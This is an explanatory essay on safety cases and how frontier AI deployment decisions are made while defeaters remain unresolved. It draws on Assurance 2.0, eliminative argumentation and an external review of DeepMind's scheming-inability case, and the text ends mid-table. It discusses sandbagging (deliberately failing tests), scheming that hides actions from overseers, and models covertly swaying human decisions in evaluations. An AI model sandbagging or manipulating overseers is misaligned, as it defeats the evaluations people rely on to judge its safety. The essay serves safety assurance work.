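# Deciding whether to deploy an AI system while doubts about its safety case remain open

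## Safety cases, defeaters and the options when doubts remain

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and carmakers, health services and high-rise builders followed. Since 2024, researchers have been adapting it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their safety policies.

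Reviewers of a safety case look for defeaters, which are specific reasons the case might be wrong. Some defeaters are usually still unresolved when someone has to decide whether to release the system, and experts disagree about what the decision-maker should then do.

### A small case

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sketches a simple safety case about cyberattacks. Its conclusion, called the top claim, is that deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Two subclaims support it. One is that the system would not make attackers more effective at known kinds of cyberattack, even with every safeguard switched off. The other is that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

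The evidence about known attacks comes from tests. The developer starts with the easiest route to harm, such as a technically minded non-expert using the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. If the model cannot help with that, it probably cannot help with anything harder. The developer then turns that route into exercises, such as capture-the-flag puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program, and measures whether the model raises the non-expert to the level of a trained apprentice. The subclaim holds if it does not and if the exercises resemble real attacks closely enough.

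Nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has imagined, so the evidence about new attacks is that the developer watches for them, has a written procedure for revising the safety case, and can respond quickly. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) analyses a version of this argument in which the developer must be able to detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days.

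Feakins and his co-authors object that this second subclaim rests directly on evidence, with no argument linking the two. The objection is reasonable, because good monitoring shows that the developer would notice a new attack, which is weaker than showing that the system poses no risk of one.

### Three kinds of defeater

*Eliminative Induction*, by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, illustrates three kinds of doubt, or defeaters, with a toy argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. A rebutting defeater is a reason the conclusion may be false, such as that Tweety may be a penguin. An undermining defeater is a reason the supporting fact may be wrong, such as that Tweety may really be a bat. An undercutting defeater is a reason the conclusion may not follow even though the supporting fact is correct, such as that Tweety may belong to a flying species but still be a chick.

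All three kinds of defeater can apply to the subclaim about known attacks. If investigators found that a teenager with no training had used a trial version of the model to get into a water company's control system, that would rebut the subclaim. If the testers had tested an earlier version of the model than the one about to ship, that would undermine the evidence. The third kind, an undercutting defeater, could arise even if the testers ran the tests properly on the right model, if customers will be able to fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). An attacker with a large collection of working exploits might then end up with a far more capable tool than the one the testers saw, so the test results would be accurate but would not support a claim about the model that attackers would actually use.

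The kind of doubt determines what work the developer needs to do. Rerunning the exercises on the right version resolves the undermining defeater, perhaps in a week. The fine-tuning problem would remain however many more exercises the developer ran on the unmodified model.

In a published safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend), partly because even people cannot cause severe harm under ordinary workplace oversight unless they are exceptionally stealthy. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) rebuts this claim with two counter-examples in which nobody was stealthy. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, and in August 2012 a bad code release at the trading firm Knight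 Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. The CrowdStrike example is better, since the reviewers had set the threshold for severe harm at $1 billion in losses, which Knight Capital does not reach.

Sources use this vocabulary differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* traces the terms "rebutting" and "undercutting" to the philosopher John Pollock. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explains that Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing safety cases, keeps to those two types. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto of a stricter method for building such cases, uses "undercutting" more broadly than above, to mean that the evidence is too weak for the confidence required. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts doubts into seven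 categories, many of them by source, such as errors in logic or conditions in the field. In one of its examples, the claim that a drone's battery holds enough charge for the flight fails if the battery monitor is uncalibrated.

### What can happen to a defeater

The fine-tuning doubt is open from the moment a reviewer writes it down. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, give exact rules for what follows. Every claim in the case has one of three values: true, false or unsupported. The steps of the argument have the form

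(side claim ∧ subclaim 1 ∧ subclaim 2) → top claim

where the side claim, in the cyber case, is that known and new attacks between them cover all cyber risk. The top claim comes out true only if everything on the left is true. An open defeater makes the claim it touches unsupported, and that value travels up the argument to the top.

Failing to establish a subclaim does not show that the risk is unacceptable, because the subclaims support the top claim but the top claim can be true without all of them. For example, a fine-tuned model might help attackers a little while the overall risk remains tolerable.

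Suppose the developer now tests the doubt by fine-tuning the model on a set of exploits and repeating the exercises. If the model does no better, the developer has refuted the defeater. The subclaim returns to its earlier value, and the doubt stays on file as commentary for anyone who raises it again. If the model improves sharply, the defeater is sustained, meaning the doubt was right and the developer has to change the case, the system or both. For example, the developer could remove fine-tuning from the product, and the defeater would no longer apply. If the results are unclear, the defeater remains open.

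Finally, someone with the authority to do so may judge the risk small enough to live with and accept the doubt as residual. In the three-valued scheme, an accepted doubt counts as false, just as a refuted one does, so the top claim can be true even though nobody has learned anything new about the model. A later reader can tell whether a doubt was accepted or refuted only from the written record. This is a good reason for people to make these judgments consciously and write them into the case, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) insist in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*.

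Goodenough and colleagues use "residual doubt" more loosely, to mean any defeater that nobody has eliminated. In their example about the keypad of a medical device, they eliminate four of six doubts and write the resulting confidence as 4|6, which is a count, not a fraction. The narrower sense is more useful to a decision-maker because it distinguishes a doubt that someone has weighed from one that nobody has looked at. "Unsupported" is similarly ambiguous. It can describe a claim that investigators have shown to have problems or one they have not finished checking, so a decision-maker who hears only that the top claim is unsupported should ask which is meant.

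In practice, records of defeaters can be messier than the scheme. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for each defeater, with a status such as open, mitigated or residual. One card describes a drone whose sensors disagree in glare or partial cloud, so that it wavers between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The card lists a fix that is not available on all airframes, and the defeater is marked "open".

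Even careful developers can have open doubts when they decide whether to deploy. Barrett and colleagues took the seven components of the cyber case that support the seven-day limit and asked how sure a developer must be of each to be 95% sure of the whole. If the components are independent and all necessary, the developer must be about 99.3% sure of each (the seventh root of 0.95). At 90% for each, confidence in the whole falls below one half. Independent lines of argument for the same claim could improve these figures, but few people could honestly claim 99.3% confidence in an estimate of how quickly a company will notice an attack that nobody has seen before.

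Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not merely because it did not crash in testing. The cyber safety case for an AI model relies heavily on how the finished model behaved in tests, so doubts about those tests weaken the main support for the case.

### Accepting the claim and permitting the act

Whether the top claim of a safety case is justified and whether deployment may go ahead are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. The first depends on evidence and reasoning. The second also depends on what the system is good for, what would be lost by waiting, who would bear the harm and which forms of deployment are available. The claim can stay unsupported for years, but leaving the decision open for that time means not deploying, which is also a choice with consequences.

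Several authors distinguish between assessing a safety case and deciding whether to deploy. Bloomfield and Rushby want every evaluation to end in a "sentencing statement" that separately records how the evaluators understand the system, what they think of the case and what they decide about deployment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes deployment protocols as determining whether, how and under what conditions a system is released. Goemans and colleagues leave the acceptable level of risk to be set outside the case, because it depends on the system's benefits. Two people could therefore agree on every line of the cyber argument and still disagree about release.

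Bloomfield and Rushby's basic requirement is that a safety case give indefeasible justification for the decision to deploy, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. By that standard, a system should not be deployed if its case fails. Outsiders sometimes cannot see any link between a case and a deployment decision. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case could not tell whether it had played a part in the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only exploratory research.

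The fine-tuning doubt shows how a decision-maker can reasonably approve a limited deployment when the safety case doesn't support the release the developer wants. Suppose the developer wants a general release with fine-tuning for every customer, and the defeater is still open. A reviewer has to conclude that the top claim is not justified for that release. The decision-maker may still approve the model for the security staff of twenty vetted companies, with fine-tuning switched off, because the doubt doesn't apply to users who can't fine-tune the model.

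A narrower release comes with a narrower safety claim, so approving it largely means accepting that claim, not answering the original question. Someone still has to argue for the narrower claim, including the parts that sound obvious, such as that the vetting works and that nobody can copy the model and fine-tune it elsewhere. Rewriting the decision is still legitimate. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) treats the decision and the safety justification as separate things for a decision-maker to understand, and reports from trials that trouble with one can sometimes be resolved by changing another.

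However the claim is worded, it may not settle whether to deploy the model. A decision-maker might approve the general release, including fine-tuning, while the claim is still unsupported, because defenders urgently need the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. That person is relying on a judgment about harms and benefits that the safety case does not contain. A decision-maker might also refuse to release the model even though the cyber claim is fully justified, because the same model might help someone make a biological weapon, a risk that belongs in a separate safety case.

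### The options

Much of the engineering literature on responding to doubt is about repairing the safety case. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) lists the possible responses to evidence against a claim: fix the system, restrict the claim to certain conditions of use, show that the evidence was mistaken, or accept less confidence. Gohar and colleagues add monitoring, for doubts that no one can fully resolve beforehand. A decision-maker can also refuse permission, temporarily or indefinitely. The table applies each option to the fine-tuning doubt.

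| Option | What it requires | Applied to the fine-tuning doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Block until answered | Someone refutes the defeater, or changes the system or the case so that it no longer applies | Fine-tune on exploits, retest, then decide |
| Accept with the doubt recorded | A person with authority assesses the risk, finds it small enough and signs for it | Release, with a written reason why attackers would gain little |
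| Approve with limits | A narrower use that the doubt does not reach, and a way to hold users to it | Release without fine-tuning |
| Add safeguards | A measure that limits the harm if the doubt is right, and evidence that the measure works | Screen customers' training data for attack material |
| Commit to monitoring | A way to notice that the doubt was right, and the power to act in time | Watch how customers use fine-tuned copies and shut down abusive ones |
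| Block as a precaution | A credible route to serious harm, without proof that the harm is likely | No release while a fine-tuned copy might enable a major attack |

Both kinds of blocking keep the model off the market, but for different reasons. A decision-maker who blocks until the doubt is answered is holding the safety case to a standard of argument, and would also block release over a credible doubt about a modest harm. One who blocks as a precaution is responding to how bad the outcome could be. The table has no row for estimating expected harm because that is a way of choosing between the rows.

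Most real approvals would combine several options, and which ones are available depends on how the developer releases the model. A developer that serves the model from its own computers can restrict its use, monitor it and withdraw it. Once the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, anyone can copy and redistribute them. As Goemans and colleagues point out, no one can then effectively take the system offline, so the developer has to foresee harm before release.

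## The rule that every credible doubt must be answered

The rule that blocks deployment until every credible doubt has an answer rests on a short argument:

1. Deploy a system only if the top claim of its safety case is justified.
2. The top claim is not justified while a credible defeater against the case has no answer.
3. So do not deploy while a credible defeater has no answer.

The third line follows from the other two, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. The rule's defenders have changed their minds about whether deliberately choosing to tolerate a doubt counts as answering it.

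### Why permission should depend on the argument

The first premise comes from fields in which serious failures must be extremely rare. Under US aviation guidance, catastrophic failures should be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the life of an aircraft type. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, translate this into no more than about one failure per billion flying hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take well over 100,000 years, so some of the confidence has to come from understanding the system before it enters service.

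Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, uses a formula to show how much that understanding is worth. If p is the probability that a system has no faults at all, and f is the chance that a faulty one fails on any single use, then

P(no failure in n uses) = p + (1 − p)(1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose the probability p that a system will never fail is 0.9, and that if it can fail, its probability f of failing on each use is one in a thousand. The chance of a thousand uses without failure is then about 94%. Over a hundred million uses, a system that can fail has almost no chance of avoiding failure, but the overall chance is still 90% because of p. The safety case justifies setting p at 0.9. If the case has a gap, the decision-maker can rely only on the record of failure-free use, and a new system has hardly any record.

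The formula is less useful for a language model. These models make mistakes every day, so the probability that one has no faults is zero unless the developer redefines a fault as something that could lead to severe harm. Rushby also says that the approach depends on engineers being able to list every contingency, which they can do for a conventional airliner but perhaps not for software whose inner workings are opaque. A decision-maker could therefore accept the first premise for flight-control software and reasonably hesitate to accept it for a chatbot, especially if holding the chatbot back has its own drawbacks.

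### Where the second premise comes from

Philosophers arrived at the second premise while trying to define knowledge. The traditional definition was justified true belief, but a case from Bertrand Russell shows its flaw. Alice looks at a clock that reads two and concludes it is two o'clock. She is right, but only because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has a good reason for it, yet few people would say she knows the time.

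In *Knowledge*, Lehrer and Paxson (1969) proposed fixing this by requiring that the justification also be undefeated. A true statement can defeat a justification even if the believer has never heard it, as "this clock has stopped" does for Alice. They exempted what they called basic knowledge, which needs no other statement to justify it (quoted in *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Lehrer & Paxson's "Knowledge"*). Safety cases contain little basic knowledge, since nearly every claim in them rests on evidence or on other claims. John Pollock's distinction between rebutting and undercutting defeaters then gave reviewers a way to search for problems.

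Rushby applied the idea to engineering but dropped the requirement of truth, because only an omniscient being could check it. Rushby calls a case indefeasible if its justification meets three conditions: the argument is logically valid, the evidence for each claim passes some threshold of credibility, and no remaining defeater would make a reasonable person withdraw the conclusion.

Rushby wants the subclaims in a safety case to entail the claim above them, because anything weaker leaves room for a defeater. Many engineers are content if the subclaims strongly suggest the claim. But an aircraft is not safe merely because its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe. Likewise, a developer who argues that a system is safe because every listed hazard is under control has to add a claim that the list is complete, and support it with evidence about who searched for hazards and how.

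One objection is that no such list is ever complete. The philosopher Carl Hempel made a similar point about scientific laws. A metal bar lengthens in proportion to its rise in temperature, unless something rigid encases it or somebody is hammering one end flat, and the list of such exceptions has no end. Rushby grants this but still prefers an explicit claim of completeness, because reviewers then know where to attack. That is a good reason to write the claim down, but a weaker reason to rely on it when deciding about a new technology, because nobody yet knows how much a diligent search tends to miss.

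### Following one doubt to the top

Bloomfield and colleagues turn the second premise into rules precise enough for software to apply. In the cyber case, let T be the top claim, K the subclaim about known attacks and N the subclaim about new ones. All three are initially true.

A reviewer now attaches the fine-tuning doubt to K, and nobody has investigated it. K becomes unsupported at once, although its test results haven't changed, because an open defeater overrides all other support for the claim. T needs both K and N, so it becomes unsupported too, even though N is still true.

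Next, the developer fine-tunes the model and finds that it improves sharply at the exercises, which sustains the defeater. K remains unsupported rather than false, because a model that does better at the exercises may still be of little use to real attackers. A sustained defeater makes a claim false only if it is what Bloomfield and colleagues call an exact defeater, one that states the opposite of the claim. K would be false, for example, if somebody established that the model does make attackers more effective. T would still only be unsupported, because T can be true even if K is false.

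| State of the doubt about K | K | N | T | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has raised it | true | true | true | None |
| Raised but not investigated | unsupported | true | unsupported | Investigate it |
| Sustained | unsupported | true | unsupported | Change the case or the system |
| Refuted | true | true | true | Keep the record |
| Accepted as residual | true | true | true | Record why the risk is small enough |

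A doubt that has been only partly answered still blocks the claim it challenges. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an electrician who has installed a light and wants to show that it is in order. A critic objects that working today is not enough, since the bulb, the switch or the wiring might soon fail. The electrician answers the concern about the bulb by showing that it is a long-life LED. But no one has investigated the switch or the wiring, so the objection stays open and the claim stays unsupported.

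### How the criterion changed

Rushby first presented the criterion at a workshop in 2016. In the version published in 2020, a case passes when there is no new information that would change the verdict or, "more realistically, we cannot imagine any". The June 2020 version of *Assurance 2.0*, which Rushby wrote with Robin Bloomfield, repeats this almost word for word.

Taken literally, the rule would fail every safety case, because anyone can imagine information that would overturn a claim about cyber risk, such as a news report tomorrow that a teenager has used the model to shut down a power station. Rushby evidently did not mean this, because the same paper refers to answering "all credible objections". But the paper still requires that "every defeater must be defeated" for a case to succeed, so it does not allow for a doubt that someone has identified, failed to refute and decided to tolerate.

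By January 2021, *Assurance 2.0* had a new version of the passage, which requires that the people responsible have attended to every doubt they have identified, and that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. It also says that there will always be residual doubts. A case can still be indefeasible if those people know about the residual doubts, have examined them and have made a conscious decision about them. The August 2025 revision of *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* keeps this position and calls indefeasibility the "stopping condition", the point at which developers and assessors may stop looking.

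Replacing imaginable information with credible doubts is a clear improvement, because there is no limit to what people can imagine. Requiring a decision about each doubt, rather than its defeat, is riskier. On its own, this change would let a reckless manager pass any case by consciously deciding to ignore its problems. The other half of the test prevents this, because a doubt that would change the conclusion may not remain, even if someone consciously accepts it. People who quote only the phrase about conscious decisions therefore describe a much weaker rule than the full test.

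### Who decides what is credible

The rule now depends heavily on the word "credible", which none of these texts defines. The propagation rules don't help, because they apply to any doubt that somebody attaches to the diagram. A person has to judge whether the doubt bears on the claim, and the software then applies the rules as if it does. Whoever decides which doubts go into the diagram therefore has a lot of influence over the result, and a developer assessing its own product has an interest in leaving doubts out.

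The defenders' main answer is to involve more people. Rushby wants several reviewers with different points of view and a written record of every challenge and reply. *Assurance 2.0* suggests having a separate team build a countercase, an argument for the opposite conclusion, because people trying to defeat a claim notice different things from people trying to support it.

They also offer a way to make the disagreement more exact. Evidence E supports a claim C only so far as E would be less likely if C were false. One measure of this, which Rushby takes from the philosophers John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, is

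[P(E | C) − P(E | not C)] / [P(E | C) + P(E | not C)]

The Kemeny-Oppenheim measure scores how strongly evidence supports a claim, from 1 for evidence that proves it, through 0 for irrelevant evidence, to −1 for evidence that disproves it. Suppose the claim is that a model cannot help attackers, and the evidence is that it failed exercises testing whether it could. If a harmless model would fail them 95% of the time and a dangerous one only 10% of the time, the score is 0.81, which is strong support. A reviewer then suggests that a dangerous model might fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If that possibility raises a dangerous model's chance of failing from 10% to 80%, the score falls to 0.09, and the same results barely support the claim.

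The two sides can now argue about one number, the chance that a dangerous model would fail, instead of whether sandbagging is a "credible" worry. But nobody knows that number. Rushby concedes that such probabilities are hard to estimate and expects people to rely mostly on skilled judgment.

Rushby draws another distinction that is probably more useful in practice. Some doubts concern the amount of evidence, such as whether a developer has run enough tests. More testing reduces these "graduated" doubts, and the developer can stop once the evidence passes the threshold. Other doubts, which Rushby calls "noetic", would make the evidence worthless if they proved correct, such as a doubt about whether the script that marks the tests is faulty. The rule requires developers to manage graduated doubts and eliminate noetic ones. Doubts about sandbagging are noetic, because a model that fails on purpose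 can do so in a thousand tests as easily as in ten.

### Doubts that should not block anything

A true report can be misleading. In philosophers' standard example, an eyewitness sees Tom Grabit steal a book from the library. Tom's mother says that Tom is away on a trip and that his identical twin was in the library that day. Anyone who heard this would stop trusting the eyewitness. But the mother has dementia, there is no twin, and Tom stole the book. Her statement is a defeater that these facts defeat. Philosophers responded by requiring that a belief have no undefeated defeaters, but whatever defeats the defeater might have a defeater of its own, and so on. Rushby leaves this regress to philosophers because engineers need well-justified beliefs but don't need a perfect definition of knowledge.

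The same thing can happen in a safety case. Suppose a fine-tuned copy of the model solves every exercise, and a month later somebody discovers that the answers were in the fine-tuning data. The alarming result was genuine but was not evidence of the model's ability. The discovery removes the reason for believing the doubt but does not refute it, so K stays unsupported until the developer repeats the experiment with clean data and finds no improvement. The rule would have delayed a safe product by a month or more, which seems acceptable because nobody could have told this doubt from a real one before the discovery.

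A more serious worry is that a determined critic could block any system by raising doubts forever. The propagation rules would allow this, since a single uninvestigated doubt, even one sentence long, makes the top claim unsupported wherever in the argument it is attached. Rushby replies that managers should screen proposed doubts for relevance, and that "nuisance" doubts become easier to dismiss as a case nears completion, because the answers are already recorded. In Rushby's example, a critic challenges the argument that Socrates is mortal because all men are by producing a CD called *The Immortal James Brown*, and the doubt is answered by pointing out that James Brown is dead.

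The rule works for James Brown, but it works less well for doubts that take much longer to answer than to raise. A critic can write "the model may be sandbagging" in a few seconds, and the developer may need months to respond. Rushby believes that people can quickly discard further doubts about a case if it is indefeasible, but this doesn't help a developer whose case isn't there yet. Screening would help, but somebody would have to decide which doubts are credible, and that person should not work for the developer or the critic.

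Finally, a credible doubt may be too small to matter. For example, automated tools for checking code leave some warnings for people to review, and people sometimes dismiss one they should not. Bloomfield and Rushby allow developers to accept such a doubt as residual if the chance of being wrong about it, combined with the worst possible consequence, falls below a threshold. They sort these doubts into four levels of severity and count the minor ones, because ten might be tolerable but a hundred would not be.

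The rule would be absurd without this allowance, but applying the allowance requires somebody to estimate likelihoods and harms, which had seemed unnecessary under a rule about the quality of an argument. The allowance also permits less for frontier AI than for most software, because even a slight chance of being wrong may exceed the threshold when the worst outcome is a disaster.

### The rule applied to a real safety case

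*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, describes what happened when reviewers took the rule seriously. Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. They used the Assurance 2.0 method. Bloomfield co-wrote the paper, so this was a demonstration by people committed to the method rather than an independent trial. The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind and worked mainly from its published documents.

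Google DeepMind argued that a model could cause severe harm by scheming only if it could both hide its actions from skilled overseers and understand its own situation. It then reported tests in which Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly at both.

Two of the reviewers went through the argument step by step and listed 20 defeaters. Google DeepMind had already noted ten of them in its own paper, including the worries that an AI might act too fast for human overseers and that the tests might not resemble real sabotage. Although Google DeepMind called these doubts important, it said the case would hold for the near future, but the reviewers thought the doubts needed answers first.

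The reviewers also graded the evidence for each claim by asking whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They gave their verdicts in words because they considered numerical estimates too subjective. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show the tested behaviours, but only weak support for the claim that matters to a deployment decision, that the model lacks these abilities in actual use.

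Their reasons are persuasive. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness were variations on one puzzle, in which the model must notice that it cannot finish a task without changing a configuration file. A model might fail all nine because it gives up easily or handles tools badly. The tests also mostly examined the model by itself, but a deployed system has memory, tools and instructions that could supply the knowledge the model lacks.

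The review then sets out three counter-cases, each directed at a part of the argument that the conclusion depends on:

- The test results cannot show that the abilities are absent. The tests are narrow, and Google DeepMind gave no argument to rule out sandbagging.
- The case relies on human oversight without saying what the oversight consists of. In one of Google DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions between 35% and 56% of the time without detection.
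- Tests of a finished product are not enough for a system that could cause severe harm. A developer also needs evidence about how it built the system and how it runs its organisation.

These objections are meant to show that the safety case has not ruled out harm from Gemini 2.5 Pro, not that the model will cause harm. Under the strict rule, one successful objection is enough to block deployment.

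The first counter-case has the widest consequences. It includes the argument that systems capable of severe harm typically need a failure probability of around one in a billion, and that no known method can demonstrate this by black-box testing. If so, better behavioural tests will never be enough, and the objection applies to any frontier safety case that relies mainly on them. The reviewers accept this, saying the gaps they found reflect the state of the field.

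It is harder to say whether the standard should be that high for this model. The reviewers based the standard partly on how widely Google might use the model internally, but the safety case left unclear whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind or the whole company of roughly 185,000 employees. The strict standard is much easier to defend for company-wide use than for use by a small research team under close supervision.

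The reviewers concluded that nobody can accept the residual risks of a case with unmitigated defeaters. Taken literally, this contradicts their own method, which lets people accept some doubts as residual. They probably meant only that nobody could accept the risks in this case, because Google DeepMind had neither estimated the risks from its open doubts nor explained why they were tolerable. The reviewers also declined to judge overall confidence in the case, because they see little value in measuring confidence in an argument that is not yet sound.

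Much of the reviewers' advice is about how to repair the case. Google DeepMind could narrow the top claim to harm from scheming, test the whole deployed system, and tie the claim to a specific set of oversight measures, so that the case would no longer apply wherever those measures were missing. Such repairs take time. One round of review took three months, and the case was meant to cover only the model and its immediate successors within four months. The reviewers say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early, on grounds they found almost at once, and asked for the missing material. They leave open whether a faster review is possible and how much earlier in a model's development reviewers would need to start.

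## Accepting a case with recorded residual doubt

A developer who can neither refute the fine-tuning doubt nor give up fine-tuning can ask someone with authority to accept the doubt as residual. The safety case then goes ahead as if the doubt made no difference, so Bloomfield and Rushby count the case as indefeasible only if someone has first shown that the risk of having misjudged the doubt is below a threshold.

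Most residual doubts have ordinary causes. Engineers may design a system to survive one failed sensor because past records suggest this is enough, but two sensors could still fail on the same mission. People who check requirements by hand also sometimes miss one.

### The four levels of severity

Bloomfield and Rushby sort residual doubts by the risk they pose:

| Level | Meaning | May it remain at final assessment? |
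|---|---|---|
| Significant | One doubt that is above the threshold by itself | No, someone must eliminate or mitigate it |
| Minor | One doubt below the threshold, though many like it might exceed the threshold together | Only as part of a manageable class |
| Manageable | A class of minor doubts whose number and combined severity stay below the threshold | Yes |
| Negligible | Doubts so trivial that even many similar ones stay below the threshold together | Yes |

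"Manageable" describes a group of minor doubts, so whether any one of them can stay unresolved depends on how many others there are. Suppose an automated tool flags possible faults in some code, and engineers dismiss the flags they consider false alarms. Each dismissal has one chance in a thousand of hiding a serious fault, and the developer will tolerate a 2% chance that any of them does. Ten dismissals carry a total risk of about 1%, twenty just under 2%, and a hundred about 9.5%. The twenty-first dismissal is no riskier than the first, but it takes the total over the limit, and the case cannot pass until someone resolves enough of the doubts to bring it back under.

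That calculation treats the mistakes as independent, but in an AI safety case many small doubts may share one cause. Ten test results might each look slightly doubtful because the model could have failed on purpose. If it did so in one test, it probably did so in the others, so a reviewer who records ten minor doubts has missed the significant doubt that deliberate failure could affect all ten results.

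Estimating the risk from a single doubt can be harder than adding up the risks from many. Bloomfield and Rushby usually judge the threshold in words rather than numbers, and Barrett and colleagues note that Assurance 2.0 doesn't seem to include a method for assessing the risk. Barrett and colleagues tried to assess a doubt about the claim that a developer would detect any new type of cyberattack within a day. To accept that doubt, somebody has to estimate how much harm an attack could do if it went unnoticed for longer. That is difficult because nobody can predict what the new attacks will look like, which is why the developer relies on monitoring. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, but the developer would then have to argue that the resilience is sufficient.

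Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), however, argue in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* that nobody should accept an argument with uncertainties remaining. Most of them work at DNV, a Norwegian assurance company. They would allow a weakly supported claim only as an assumption, and only if someone can enforce it or can detect its failure and respond. If the assumption concerns something outside the developer's control, it must be reasonable to demand that somebody else control it.

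Their example compares a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs with an expert who inspects the structure up close. The safety case can assume that the photographs cover everything the expert would have examined, because the operator can check this. But it cannot assume that experts would find as many cracks in pictures as in person, so the top claim stays uncertain.

To assess the risk from fine-tuning, Bloomfield and Rushby would ask how likely it is that attackers would gain much from it and how bad that would be, while Hafver and colleagues would ask whether the developer could spot a dangerous fine-tuned copy and shut it down. For frontier AI, the second question is often easier to answer, because developers know more about what they can shut down than about what attackers will do. It also rules out more deployments, since a developer that has published a model's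 weights can no longer shut down copies of it. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tried their method on a real case.

### Counting the doubts that remain

Eliminative argumentation instead counts the doubts the developer has eliminated, as in the medical keypad example. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) takes the idea from Francis Bacon, who held that a hypothesis gains support as people rule out the reasons it might be false.

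They illustrate it with a program made of four blocks of code. An "egregious" error is one that makes the program fail every time it runs the block containing the error. A single test runs blocks 1, 2 and 4 and succeeds. Goodenough and colleagues list eight doubts about the claim that no block contains an egregious error:

- Each of the four blocks might contain one. The test eliminates this doubt for three blocks, leaving block 3.
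- Running every block successfully might not show that the blocks are free of such errors. A short proof eliminates this doubt.
- The test itself might be misleading, because the method for judging success is faulty, the results belong to an older version, or the record of which blocks ran is wrong. Nobody has investigated these three doubts.

The developer has therefore eliminated four doubts out of eight, for a score of 4/8.

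The count of resolved doubts shows progress more clearly than an ordinary probability does. If one block in a thousand contains an egregious error, the chance that the program has none rises only from 99.6% before the test to 99.9% after it. Counting only the doubts about the blocks, the score rises from 0/4 to 3/4, and the list shows that block 3 needs testing next.

The count is much weaker as a measure of safety. Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge that some doubts are more likely or more important than others, which a simple count ignores. They also show that the score depends on how the developer arranges the argument. The program has only two paths, so a developer who argued path by path would score 1/2 after the same test, compared with 3/4 for arguing block by block, even though block 3 is untested in both cases.

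The score of 4/8 also doesn't show that three of the four eliminations rely on the test, while the three uninvestigated doubts are about whether that test can be trusted. If the results turned out to belong to an older version, the score would fall to 1/8.

The score also creates poor incentives. A reviewer who thinks of four new doubts can lower it from 4/4 to 4/8, which makes the case look worse even though people now understand it better. A developer can raise the score by inventing easy doubts and answering them. Gohar and colleagues call such manipulation "defeater hacking", which also includes leaving out or misclassifying serious doubts.

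Still, the count has one clear advantage over the four levels, because accepted doubts remain in it as doubts that nobody has eliminated. Under Assurance 2.0, accepting a doubt has the same effect on the argument as eliminating it.

### How small doubts add up

Barrett and colleagues used two methods to work out that a developer needs about 99.3% confidence in each of seven components to be 95% sure of meeting the seven-day limit. Three of the components are subclaims that the developer detects the attack within one day, updates the safety case within five more, and takes the model offline within another day. Each subclaim has a side claim, which states a condition that the reasoning depends on, and the seventh component is a side claim for the step that combines the subclaims.

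The product method multiplies the confidence in each component. If every component has the same confidence p, then

p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9927

The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubt in each component, 1 − p, and subtracts the total from 1:

1 − 7(1 − p) = 7p − 6 = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9929

Someone that reliable would be wrong about only one such claim in 140.

The product method assumes that the components are independent. The sum of doubts gives a lower limit that holds however they are related. The two methods agree closely when confidence is high and diverge as it falls:

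| Confidence in each of seven components | Product | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 90% | 48% | 30% |
| 80% | 21% | 0% |

In both methods, the result depends only on the confidence in the components at the bottom of the argument, so removing a component raises the result, as Bloomfield and Rushby recognised. With seven components at 99% each, the product is 93.2%. If the developer deletes one of them along with its evidence, the product rises to 94.1%. The deletion leaves a gap in the argument, which a logical check should catch but the product doesn't show.

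In a note added to their paper in August 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either method for general use. They set out a replacement that December. The new method, described by Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, starts by asking why a claim has several subclaims and chooses the formula accordingly. Their own comparison uses three subclaims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%:

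| How the subclaims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
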